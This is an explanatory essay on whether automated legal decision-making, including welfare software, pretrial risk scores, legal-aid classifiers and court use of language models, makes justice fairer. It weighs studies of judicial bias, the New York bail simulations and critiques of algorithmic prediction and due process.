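# Does automated legal decision-making make justice fairer?

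## What automated law is, and three ways it can be fair or unfair

Automated law is software that applies a legal rule to a person's case, or produces a score, recommendation or draft that a legal decision is based on. Welfare agencies use it to calculate payments and debts, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and legal aid offices use it to sort requests for help. Some of these programs do little more than arithmetic. Others are language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read case files and write legal analysis. Courts have adopted these mostly since 2024.

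People disagree about whether all this makes justice fairer. This is partly because they dispute the evidence, and partly because "fair" has several meanings in law and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest system is a legal rule written as code. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of the British evidence for the Nuffield Foundation, describes such programs as following "if-then" logic that someone specified in advance. They do not learn from data. An imaginary welfare rule might let a claimant earn £100 a week and then remove 50 pence of benefit for every further pound. For a claimant who earned £160, the program subtracts £30 from the payment, or records a £30 debt if the agency has already paid the full amount. Anyone with the code can trace how the program calculated the figure, but the figure can still be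 wrong if the earnings record is inaccurate or the programmer misread the statute.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to be rearrested or miss court, which a judge or parole board sees before deciding. The "AI" used in bail and sentencing is often a score simple enough to calculate by hand. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American example, combines nine factors. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the PSA's designers appear to have found the weight of each factor by logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. COMPAS, a commercial score whose maker publishes little about how it works, also seems to be close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found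 only one instrument in use that relies on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Classifiers put a piece of text into one of several categories. Justice Connect, an Australian organisation, uses one to route requests for free legal help. A person describes the problem in ordinary words, the classifier assigns it to an area of law based on past requests, and the request goes to a team that handles such matters.

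Language models have the most varied uses because they generate text. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen, China, that systematically uses one to write judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Language models write fluently whether or not they are correct, and even those with access to legal databases sometimes invent facts or authorities.

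### Advising and deciding

Any of these systems can advise a human or decide alone. The welfare program could show a caseworker its £30 figure as a suggestion, or it could send the claimant a demand that no human has checked. In the criminal courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cover, judges still set bail and pass sentence themselves, with or without a score. China's top court takes the same position on AI in general. It adopted a principle of "assistive trials" in December 2022, and its president repeated in March 2026 that AI must keep an assistive role (Caixin Global, 2026).

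In practice the line is less clear than these policies suggest. An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A caseworker who approves every figure on the screen has left the decision to the program, even if the manual assigns it to the caseworker. The order of events probably matters too. The Shenzhen judge commits to an outcome before the model writes anything, whereas a bail judge sees the score before deciding.

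Even the people involved can describe the same tool differently. Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026, and LAist reported that it can draft orders and produce research memos. Lawrence Riff, the court's supervising civil judge, said in an interview for the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) that fears of judges using generative AI to draft orders are misplaced. These accounts can both be true, because the tool may be able to draft orders without judges using it to do so.

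Sargeant looked for human review in 45 British tools and found it recorded for 17, absent for 10 and unclear for 18. These counts come from developers' descriptions of their designs, not from observing staff. A tool without human review is not necessarily judging cases, because most public-facing tools give information or direct people to help.

### Three senses of fairness

The rest of the subject turns on three terms.

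- Procedural fairness means that an impartial decision-maker hears you, gives you reasons and leaves you able to challenge the result.
- Substantive equity means that outcomes do not put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. A gap between groups can have a lawful reason, so arguments about equity are often arguments about the word "unjustified".
- Access to justice is the practical ability to learn one's rights, get help and have a dispute resolved at bearable cost and delay.

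Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice. She cannot afford a lawyer, and the local advice office has no appointment for three weeks, so she asks a free chatbot. It replies within seconds that she has fourteen days to file an answer with the court. That is the rule in a neighbouring state, but in hers the limit is five days. On the eighth day the court rules for the landlord because it has heard nothing from her. Free help at the time she needed it is a good part of access to justice, but she lost her hearing because the chatbot's answer was wrong.

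Suppose instead that she files on time, but her court uses software that rules on the papers the same day. She avoids months of waiting to learn whether she will be evicted. She also never gets to tell a judge that the landlord refused her rent in March, which no document records. If the software also misreads filings from tenants who write in a second language more often than it misreads other filings, those tenants will lose more cases for a reason unrelated to their leases, and the average time to a ruling will not show it. A court without software can fail in the opposite way, by giving every tenant a full hearing but holding it a year late.

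### Compared with what?

Whether the chatbot leaves the tenant better or worse off depends on what would have happened without it, as well as on its error rate. A chatbot that gets one deadline in five wrong compares badly with a competent housing lawyer. It may still be better than no advice if most tenants without advice miss the deadline anyway. But it may do harm if she would otherwise have phoned the court and got the right date from a clerk. The comparison with no help is the hardest to make because, as Sargeant points out, many people's legal needs never reach an adviser or a court and so leave no record.

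Delay should be treated the same way. A claimant with no income may be better off with a somewhat less careful decision on a benefit claim this week than with a better one next year. But if the quick decision is a wrong refusal that takes a year to appeal, the claimant would have been better off waiting.

Where the alternative to automation is an unaided judge, there is a good deal of research on how judges decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect experiments in which judges and jurors, working from written case descriptions, showed anchoring (an early number pulls later estimates towards it) and hindsight bias, and treated members of other groups worse than their own. In asylum and immigration courts, researchers found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random. Judges may also use less of the file than they believe. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001),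 a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants. These studies establish that human judgment is open to bias and inconsistency but, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, they do not give an error rate for judges to compare with a tool's.

### Three questions about any tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research on risk scores into three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it outperforms the human, and whether the human decides better with it.

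Their notation precisely distinguishes three questions. Let Y be what actually happens, for instance whether a released defendant misses court. The tool computes a prediction f(X) from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information only the judge can see, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The first question, predictive validity, is how close f(X) comes to Y. The second, machine against human, is whether f(X) comes closer to Y than g(X, U, ε) does. The third compares what the judge decides alone with what the judge decides after seeing the tool's prediction. In both cases, the judge may also care about deterrence or retribution, which no prediction captures.

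Researchers usually measure predictive validity by the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools therefore have real but modest predictive power, ranking such pairs correctly roughly two times in three or a little more often.

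Studies disagree about whether judges do worse than algorithms. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The PSA did worse, with a higher false positive rate, which is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom a tool wrongly flags. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions with a more elaborate algorithm of their own and found that it did better than judges. Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate it.

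An algorithm that predicts better than a judge does not necessarily improve the judge's decisions. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Judges who distrust a good tool will not benefit from it. A tool less accurate than the judge could in principle still help if it caught mistakes that judges make when tired. The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, with a sample of 1,891, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it.

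The three questions also apply to other systems, though less easily. For Justice Connect's classifier, they are whether it sorts requests correctly, whether it does so better than an intake worker, and whether people reach the right lawyer sooner. A draft judgment is harder to test because no later event reveals whether its legal reasoning was right, which is partly why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores as their main case. Their questions also concern the quality of predictions and decisions. A court could do well on all three and still deny people a hearing, so procedural fairness needs separate evidence.

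### How widespread it is

Judges' use of AI is now common, although much of it is infrequent. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* and received 112 replies. Over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work and 38.4% never had, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30%. Five judges (4.5%) said that they used AI to "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) that they used it to "make decisions". Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. Some answers also seem inconsistent, since fifteen judges who had reported using a named tool later said that they do not use AI in their work.

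Brazil's courts have adopted AI quickly. A survey by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), found AI projects in operation at 33 courts, 64.7% of those that responded. In the CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), 81.5% of the projects listed date from 2024 or 2025. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports council data showing that only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose when they use AI. In China, the Shenzhen court has said that dozens more cities will get its system (Zheng, 2026).

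The 45 UK tools that Sargeant counted come mainly from civil, family and administrative justice. Of these, 27 are live, 12 are in pilots and 6 are exploratory, and 28 use language models. The true extent of automated law must be larger, because the count leaves out basic rule-based automation and the private use of chatbots by judges, lawyers and litigants. No evaluation has been published for 38 of the tools. Of the seven evaluations that exist, three are the government's assessments of its own tools and one was paid for by a vendor. Sargeant found no British study of what happened to the people whose cases an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided. One evaluation, a randomised trial, is under way. It tests Housing Helper, a chatbot that offers housing advice and drafts letters for people in a position similar to the tenant's, and its results are due in spring 2027.

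## The case that machines make law fairer

Few researchers have measured what happens to people whose cases a machine handled, so the argument that machines make law fairer relies mostly on research about human judges. Supporters argue that judges disagree with one another and with themselves, and that some treat certain groups worse without knowing it. A program gives the same answer to the same facts. When it makes errors, outsiders can measure them and its designers can correct them, which is rarely possible with a judge. And because a program's decisions cost little, they could reach people who now wait years for a decision or never get one.

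### How human judges decide

Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* cites a study of American immigration judges in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Both sat in Miami, where the court assigned cases at random. If the two judges had similar cases, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have won before one and lost before the other. Assuming the law has a right answer in each case, one of the judges would have been wrong about each of those applicants. These two are the extremes of a single court, and most pairs of judges differ by less.

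Experiments on anchoring isolate a single irrelevant influence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a fictional shoplifting case and had them roll loaded dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand. Participants who rolled a three chose sentences averaging about five months, while those who rolled a nine chose about eight.

The evidence on in-group bias is more mixed. Shayo and Zussman (2011) studied Israeli small claims courts, which assign cases to Jewish and Arab judges more or less at random. A claim was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge shared the plaintiff's ethnicity, and the bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism nearby in the previous year. But Ash and colleagues found average effects close to zero for both gender and religion in over five million Indian criminal cases. *Measuring Racial Discrimination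 in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the release decisions themselves, rather than to differences in the two groups' average risk of misconduct.

A famous study of Israeli parole hearings is weaker evidence than it looks. Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none just before a meal break, then returned to about 65%. Many writers, including Buckland, cite this as evidence that hungry judges are stricter. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random. The boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, and such prisoners win parole less often anyway. Favourable rulings also take longer, and Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that part of the drop could arise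 if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. Hunger may still affect rulings, but probably by much less than the original drop.

### Treating identical cases identically

A rule written in code gives the same result for the same inputs, and it is unaffected by tiredness or dislike of a defendant. (Language models are a partial exception, because they can answer the same question differently at different times.) Consistent, impersonal decisions appeal especially to formalists, who think cases should be decided strictly by the legal rule, without regard to sympathy or other factors it leaves out. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) addresses textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute. Kieffaber imagines a republic founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them.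 The model can also give advisory opinions, so people can find out how the law applies to them before they act. Kieffaber argues that anyone who does not welcome this system is not really a textualist.

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) uses baseball to answer an objection many lawyers would raise, that judges need room to bend a rule. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and the automated system tested in the minor leagues is far more precise. Umpires also tend to call more strikes when one team is far ahead, which some fans may like because it shortens a dull game. Hasday replies that a league could program that bias into the machine if it wanted to, but doubts that a league or a court system would ever openly agree to do so and sees no consensus that such biases are good.

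Hasday considers the strongest objection to be that some useful flexibility may survive only because nobody has to announce it. Relying on a single program is also risky, because a mistake in it affects every game, not just one as an umpire's would. Similarly, a benefit calculator built on a misreading of a statute would be consistent but wrong for every claimant. Hasday suggests that human judges could keep the unclear cases. A judge would decide first and the losing side could appeal to a machine, but if the machine reached the same result, the appellant would pay the other side's legal fees. People would then have a reason to appeal only when the judge was clearly wrong.

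### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the most influential evidence that an algorithm could outperform judges. It examines arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Bail decisions suit this comparison because judges are supposed to base them only on a prediction, without weighing punishment or deterrence.

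The researchers trained a model to use a defendant's record and current charge to predict whether that person would miss court, their main measure of "crime". The model consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could not assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data.

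The researchers' solution relies on the fact that New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each see 100 defendants, with the lenient judge releasing 90 and the strict judge 80. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be similar. The researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and have the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released. The data show what all of them did, so nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. If 12 of these 80 missed court, compared with 16 of the 80 the strict judge released, the model chose better.

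Simulating a policy for the whole city requires some guesswork, because even lenient judges jail some people. Kleinberg and colleagues tried different assumptions about these defendants. They estimated that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Hasday notes that the lower ends of these ranges are 14.4% for crime and 18.5% for jailing.

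The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that nine in ten people in the city's jails were Black or Hispanic, so those groups would benefit most from a large fall in jailing.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would decide rather than what defendants would do. Releasing people according to that model produced less crime than the judges' actual decisions. This is good evidence of noise, because the second model learned the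 judges' general habits, including their bad ones, but not their variation from case to case.

### Could the judges have known something?

The judges may have been pursuing other goals or had information that the data leave out. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test of whether any private information, combined with any of a range of preferences, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

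Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 low-risk defendants and releases 95, of whom 5 miss court. At most 10 of the 100 would miss court if all were released, because the judge jailed only 5. A strict judge sees a similar group and releases 75, of whom 5 miss court. So at most 5 of the 25 people the strict judge jailed, or 20%, would have missed court. Suppose the strict judge also releases some high-risk defendants, and 40% of them miss court. Jailing some of these high-risk defendants instead of some of the 25 low-risk ones would have led to fewer missed court dates, whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom.

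*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in total. At least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and the share rose as high as 32% depending on whether the analysis let judges' preferences vary by the defendant's race, age or type of charge. Counting rearrests as well as missed court dates raised the share to at least 64%. The judges who made mistakes underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. All of the largest errors involved defendants at the two ends of the risk range, and at least three-quarters of those errors involved Black defendants.

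The test still depends on an assumption about what judges care about. Suppose a judge releases parents for the sake of their children, and parents miss court more often than other defendants. If the data do not record who is a parent, the judge's deliberate choice could look like a mistake. The results also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

The case for replacing judges is weaker than the case that some of them make mistakes. For judges who failed the test, a statistical rule did at least as well as they did under most assumptions about how harmful it is to jail someone needlessly. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when Rambachan replaced every judge with the rule, the result depended on how heavily policymakers weighed each kind of error.

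### The objection that these are only simulations

No court used the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built, and their estimates assume that judges would follow its recommendations. New York later introduced a different release assessment, based on over 1.6 million cases. The behavioural design organisation ideas42 (2021), which worked on it, was concerned from the start that judges might ignore it. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports a study that found judges were more likely to disregard its release recommendations for Black defendants. Risk scores used in courts have had much smaller effects than the simulations predicted.

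Critics also question what the simulations measure. Hasday points out that a missed court date is a poor measure of flight, because people miss court when they are ill, cannot find childcare or forget. Some critics also want bail courts to make reducing racial disparities a goal, alongside preventing flight and crime.

Supporters reply that the simulations were meant to show how much room for improvement exists. Rambachan and Ludwig describe perfect compliance as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues say that prediction has value only if courts build it properly into their decisions. If judges ignore good advice, or ignore it selectively depending on a defendant's race, supporters can take that as further evidence against relying on human discretion. I think this reply supports the claim that judges make avoidable errors, but not predictions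 of what would happen if a court adopted a score.

### Finding discrimination in a machine

The main argument of *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* is about how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. Someone who suspects a judge or employer of discrimination has to find out the reasons for the decision, but people lie about their reasons and often do not know them. A gap in outcomes between groups is not proof either, because it may reflect real differences that arose before the decision.

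Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading an algorithm's code may not reveal what it will do, but investigators can test it by running it. For example, they can change only the sex in a rejected applicant's file and see whether the result changes. They can also examine the training data, the past records used to build the model, and find out what outcome its designers told it to predict. This lets them trace a gap between groups to its source, such as a badly chosen goal, missing information or inequality outside the decision process. A good record will also show whether a human overrode the algorithm.

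Correcting for bias may mean giving the algorithm more information. Suppose teachers write weaker college references for Black students than for equally able white students. An algorithm given data on race could learn that Black students do better at college than their references suggest, and adjust its predictions. Without that data, it would treat the references as equally reliable for both groups. Discrimination law often discourages decision-makers from using race, so the better correction may be legally difficult.

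Machines can be easier to audit than judges, but only if people outside the developer have access to them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store their data and models and make them available for testing. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. In many places, nobody outside the developer can audit these tools. The maker of COMPAS discloses little, and few of the British tools that Sargeant counted have a published evaluation.

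### Decisions for people who cannot afford them

The last argument is about cost. According to Buckland, the Crown Courts of England and Wales had more than 60,000 outstanding cases at the end of 2022, and many people cannot afford a lawyer. In Tews (2026), *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, the legal scholar Benjamin Alarie discusses how AI could make the legal system more accessible. Volokh (2019) goes further in *Chief Justice Robots*, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI should be allowed to act as a judge.

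Volokh proposes a blind test. An AI and ten average human judges would each write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would assess them without knowing who wrote which. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as those of the average human judge. It would not have to match the best judges, because most litigants do not get them. An AI could also write full reasons for every ruling, whereas busy judges often decide motions in a single line.

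The weak point is using persuasion as the standard, because language models can write convincingly about cases that do not exist. The panel would have to check the cited authorities as well as read the arguments. Volokh accepts that persuasion is not enough for disputed facts and would test an AI's fact-finding on cases where the organisers already know the truth.

Volokh would start with work that a human judge reviews, such as draft opinions, and give the AI power to decide only if judges almost never had to change its drafts. AI could decide arbitrations before it decides court cases, because the parties can choose arbitration. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, and approve an AI arbitrator only if it reached those results. Volokh thinks the United States would generally have to amend its federal and state constitutions to allow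 AI judges in ordinary courts.

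## The case that machines make law less fair

Most critics of automated law accept that human judges are biased, but they argue that the qualities supporters admire in machines, such as consistency, low cost and reliance on data, cause harm of their own. In August 2018 more than a hundred American civil rights organisations said in a joint statement that courts should not use risk scores in pretrial decisions. Critics now make similar objections to AI in courts generally. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Satterthwaite (2025) holds that the right to an impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge.

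The case consists of five arguments, and a person can accept some and reject others. Evidence could refute parts of it, but other parts would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than judges.

### Predicting from an unequal past

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people, a tool that accurately predicts arrest will rate Black people as riskier on average. Removing race and everything that correlates with it from the inputs does not solve this, because the gap is in the arrests themselves. The gap in ratings can shrink only if the tool becomes less accurate.

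Arrests are also a poor measure of crime. Suppose 100 people carry illegal drugs in each of two districts with equal populations. Police search heavily in the first district and catch 40 of them, but catch only 10 in the second. A tool trained on those arrests would rate residents of the first district as four times as risky, although people in both carry drugs at the same rate. If police keep searching as before, next year's arrests will match the prediction and the tool will look accurate.

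Better data would not satisfy every critic. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) points out that accurate sorting reproduces an existing pattern in a way that more random procedures do not. If one group of 100 defendants includes 40 high-risk people and another group of 100 includes 20, a perfect tool jails 40 from the first and 20 from the second. A court that jailed 30 people at random from each group would have no gap, but on average 42 of the 60 would not be high-risk. Random selection is a poor way to get equality, but the example shows why a more accurate tool can widen a gap between groups.

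Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* (2025) opposes any attempt to predict crime. It argues that predictive tools undermine the presumption of innocence by moving attention from what people did to vague notions of risk, and it calls for a ban on predictive policing systems that profile people.

Mayson gives the best reply. She thinks it would be a mistake to reject algorithms and leave prediction to judges. A judge who reads a criminal record is also predicting from past arrests, and may add their own prejudice. Mayson expects judges working alone to produce racial gaps that are larger and harder to see than those algorithms produce. She admits that the evidence on accuracy is "not watertight", and that adding a score to a judge's own prediction probably compounds the bias of both.

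Studies can test whether a score widens racial gaps by comparing similar cases decided with and without it. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* cites a 2018 survey in which over 80% of public defenders believed that the tools made disparities worse, but their impressions are weaker evidence than such a comparison. No study can settle whether a state may jail people for a risk that its own past injustice helped create. Mayson's reply does not answer critics who want courts to stop predicting crime altogether, and she says that this is the debate people should be having.

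### Law made by programmers

When American agencies make a general rule, they usually publish a draft and let the public comment. When they decide one person's case, they owe that person notice and a chance to be heard. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that software both makes rules and decides cases without the safeguards of either process. Programmers alter rules as they translate them into code, and the software then applies the altered rule to thousands of cases, although no official adopted it and nobody outside the agency can read it.

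Colorado's benefits system is Citron's main example. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Some errors gave people benefits they were not entitled to, such as food stamps for students who did not work the required hours. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, and state auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications they sampled. These errors occurred even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised the decisions.

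Citron also explains why hearings may not expose such faults. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its benefit against its cost. If an expert would charge $20,000 to find the faulty rule that cost a claimant $1,500, the expense looks excessive in that one case. If the same rule had wrongly refused 1,000 people $1,500 each, finding it would be worth $1.5 million, but a court that considers one claimant at a time may never count the other people's losses.

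Changing a tool's settings can have the same effect as changing a rule. According to Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk assessment tool so that it could no longer recommend release, without going through formal rulemaking. One study estimated that this cut releases by half. Someone also has to decide which risk scores count as "high", such as whether a 20% chance of missing court does. HRDAG calls such cut-offs policy decisions, not scientific facts.

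Defenders of automation can reply that officials have always misread rules, and that a caseworker's misreading is harder to find than an error in code. Citron could count the wrong rules in Colorado's system because the state's release notes recorded the corrections. This reply is good where agencies publish their code and test it against the law before using it. But Colorado piloted its system in a few counties for twenty days, and the system kept no record of the facts and law behind each decision. Citron wants better notice, testing and record-keeping, not an end to automation. Lawyers can check whether code matches a statute, but who should set a cut-off and whether the public should have a say are political questions.

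### Judging the person and the case

Many critics believe that people should be judged on their own case, not on the record of people like them. In *Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, a paper for a UN expert meeting, Kraft-Buchman lists "group-based rather than individualized assessments" among the ways algorithmic tools violate due process. If one defendant missed a court date because she was in hospital and another because he left the state, a score that counts missed dates treats them alike. A public defender quoted by HRDAG complained that the tools "don't ask why someone might miss court".

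The usual reply is that all legal rules generalise. A voting age of 18 excludes some well-informed teenagers and admits some ignorant adults. Judges generalise too, and Mayson thinks they may do so more than statistical models and with less basis. But the defendant who was in hospital can show a judge her discharge letter, while a score may not account for it. She needs a chance to add the fact that makes her different, and a court could give her one while still using a score. Whether such hearings improve predictions is an empirical question, but one could also argue on principle that she is owed a hearing even if it makes predictions slightly worse.

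Another version of the argument concerns hard cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr, who identify three kinds of case that existing law does not settle:

- Novelty, where the law did not anticipate the facts. A court might have to decide whether an old ban on vehicles in a park covers delivery drones.
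- Imprecision, where everyone agrees on the facts but the standard is vague, such as whether nine days was a "reasonable time" to repair a boiler.
- Incommensurability, where interests have no common measure, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish and a family's privacy.

Alston and Lehr argue that a program can weigh evidence only after someone has fixed the values to weigh it against, and that in a hard case the court has to decide those values. They think this will remain true however capable AI becomes. If a machine decides such a case, the people who design and govern the machine make the political choice instead of the court. Alston and Lehr would still let AI help with routine matters and limit bias and noise. Their argument therefore gives little reason to object to a program that calculates most welfare payments, though someone still has to notice when a claim that looks routine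 is a hard one.

Several judges have recently defended human judging in similar terms. In the lecture *All the Right Notes*, Lee (2026), a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, distinguishes information from judgment. Lee argues that a machine may find the best way to reach an objective, but making it more sophisticated will not establish why anyone should prefer that objective. Lee would keep AI out of decisions whose legitimacy depends on human judgment, but sees little sense in paying people to do work that doesn't require it. Satterthwaite sets a different limit, saying that even people with small claims should not have to give up a human judge, because a sum that is minor to a court may matter enormously to the claimant. That would rule out compulsory machine judges in the simple, low-value disputes where many reformers would like to start.

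Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, thinks judging requires empathy and a moral and emotional response, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (June 2026). He also predicts that people will accept an unfavourable decision less readily from a machine than from a human. Experiments can test this prediction, although the answer may change as people get used to AI. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of fairness, because people can accept unfair decisions.

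This position is hardest to defend if machines judge better than humans. Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*, reports that Peter Quinlan, the chief justice of Western Australia, fears AI could one day produce outcomes that are as learned as those of human judges, but fairer and more predictable. If that happened, critics who object to machines because they make mistakes would have to support their use. Critics who think that only a human may judge another human could still object, but they would have to explain why litigants should accept the extra mistakes human judges make.

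### The same mistake for everyone

The consistency that supporters count as a strength also makes an automated system repeat its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people all qualify for a benefit and belong to 20 equally common types, such as carers, recent movers and people with irregular pay. Each of 100 judges hears five claims of each type and wrongly refuses everyone of one type. Five judges make this mistake for each type, so together the judges wrongly refuse 500 people, 25 of each type. A single system that misreads irregular pay also wrongly refuses 500 people, but all of them have irregular pay.

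The total is the same, but the judges refuse only about 25 of the 500 people with irregular pay, while the system refuses all of them. Appeals widen the difference, because a second judge chosen at random has only a 4 in 99 chance of having the same blind spot, while the system gives the same answer when a claimant asks it to decide again.

| Wrong refusals that remain | 100 judges | One system |
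|---|---|---|
| Before any appeal | 500 | 500 |
| If one person in ten appeals | about 452 | 500 |
| If everyone appeals once | about 20 | 500 |

Most of the judges' advantage therefore disappears if few people appeal. The errors "cancel" only in the sense that no single group bears them all. If one judge wrongly refuses someone, another judge's correct decision in a different case doesn't help that person.

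The strongest point in the system's favour is that engineers need to fix it only once, while correcting one judge leaves 99 others unchanged. Suppose 10,000 new claims arrive every year. If everyone appeals, the judges leave about 100 people wrongly refused over five years, and the system would pass that number in about ten weeks. If only one person in ten appeals, the judges leave about 2,260 wrongly refused, and the system would do less harm if engineers fixed it within about four and a half years.

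These figures are based on a system with one fault and a repair that does not introduce another. Colorado's system had hundreds of faults, and correcting the rule on cancer patients took about two years even though a newspaper had reported the problem. Appeals to a human can help, but Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

The example also assumes that judges have different blind spots, but real judges share some of them. New York's bail judges, for instance, tended to give too much weight to the current charge, and an appeal to a second judge with the same habit would not correct the error. The argument about repeated error is one of the easiest of the five to test, because researchers could give the same files to many judges and several systems and measure how far their errors overlap.

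### Who meets the machine first

The last argument is about power. The subtitle of Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which Mayson cites, sums it up: *How High-Tech Tools Profile, Police, and Punish the Poor*. Poor people depend more on public agencies, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) says that underfunded American agencies turned to automation especially to contain costs. Texas expected its benefits system to let it cut 60% of eligibility workers within two years, according to Citron, and Florida's Department of Children and Family Services cut its workforce by 43% after automating benefits. These cuts also removed people who might have explained a refusal or noticed that it was wrong.

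Money also affects who can challenge a decision. Satterthwaite notes that large law firms can afford specialised legal AI, while poorer lawyers and their clients often have to use cheaper tools that may be less accurate. Her worst case is a government that replaces free legal aid lawyers with a cheap program. She also observes that people without good internet access are often those whose legal needs go unmet.

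However, the system also served poor people badly before automation. In 1976 a federal court held that delays in Social Security disability appeals denied applicants due process. People who urgently need benefits could gain the most from quick decisions, provided those decisions are right. Researchers can check which groups are subject to automated decisions first, how often the system wrongly refuses them and how many of them appeal. They can then compare the results with those from offices that still rely on caseworkers.

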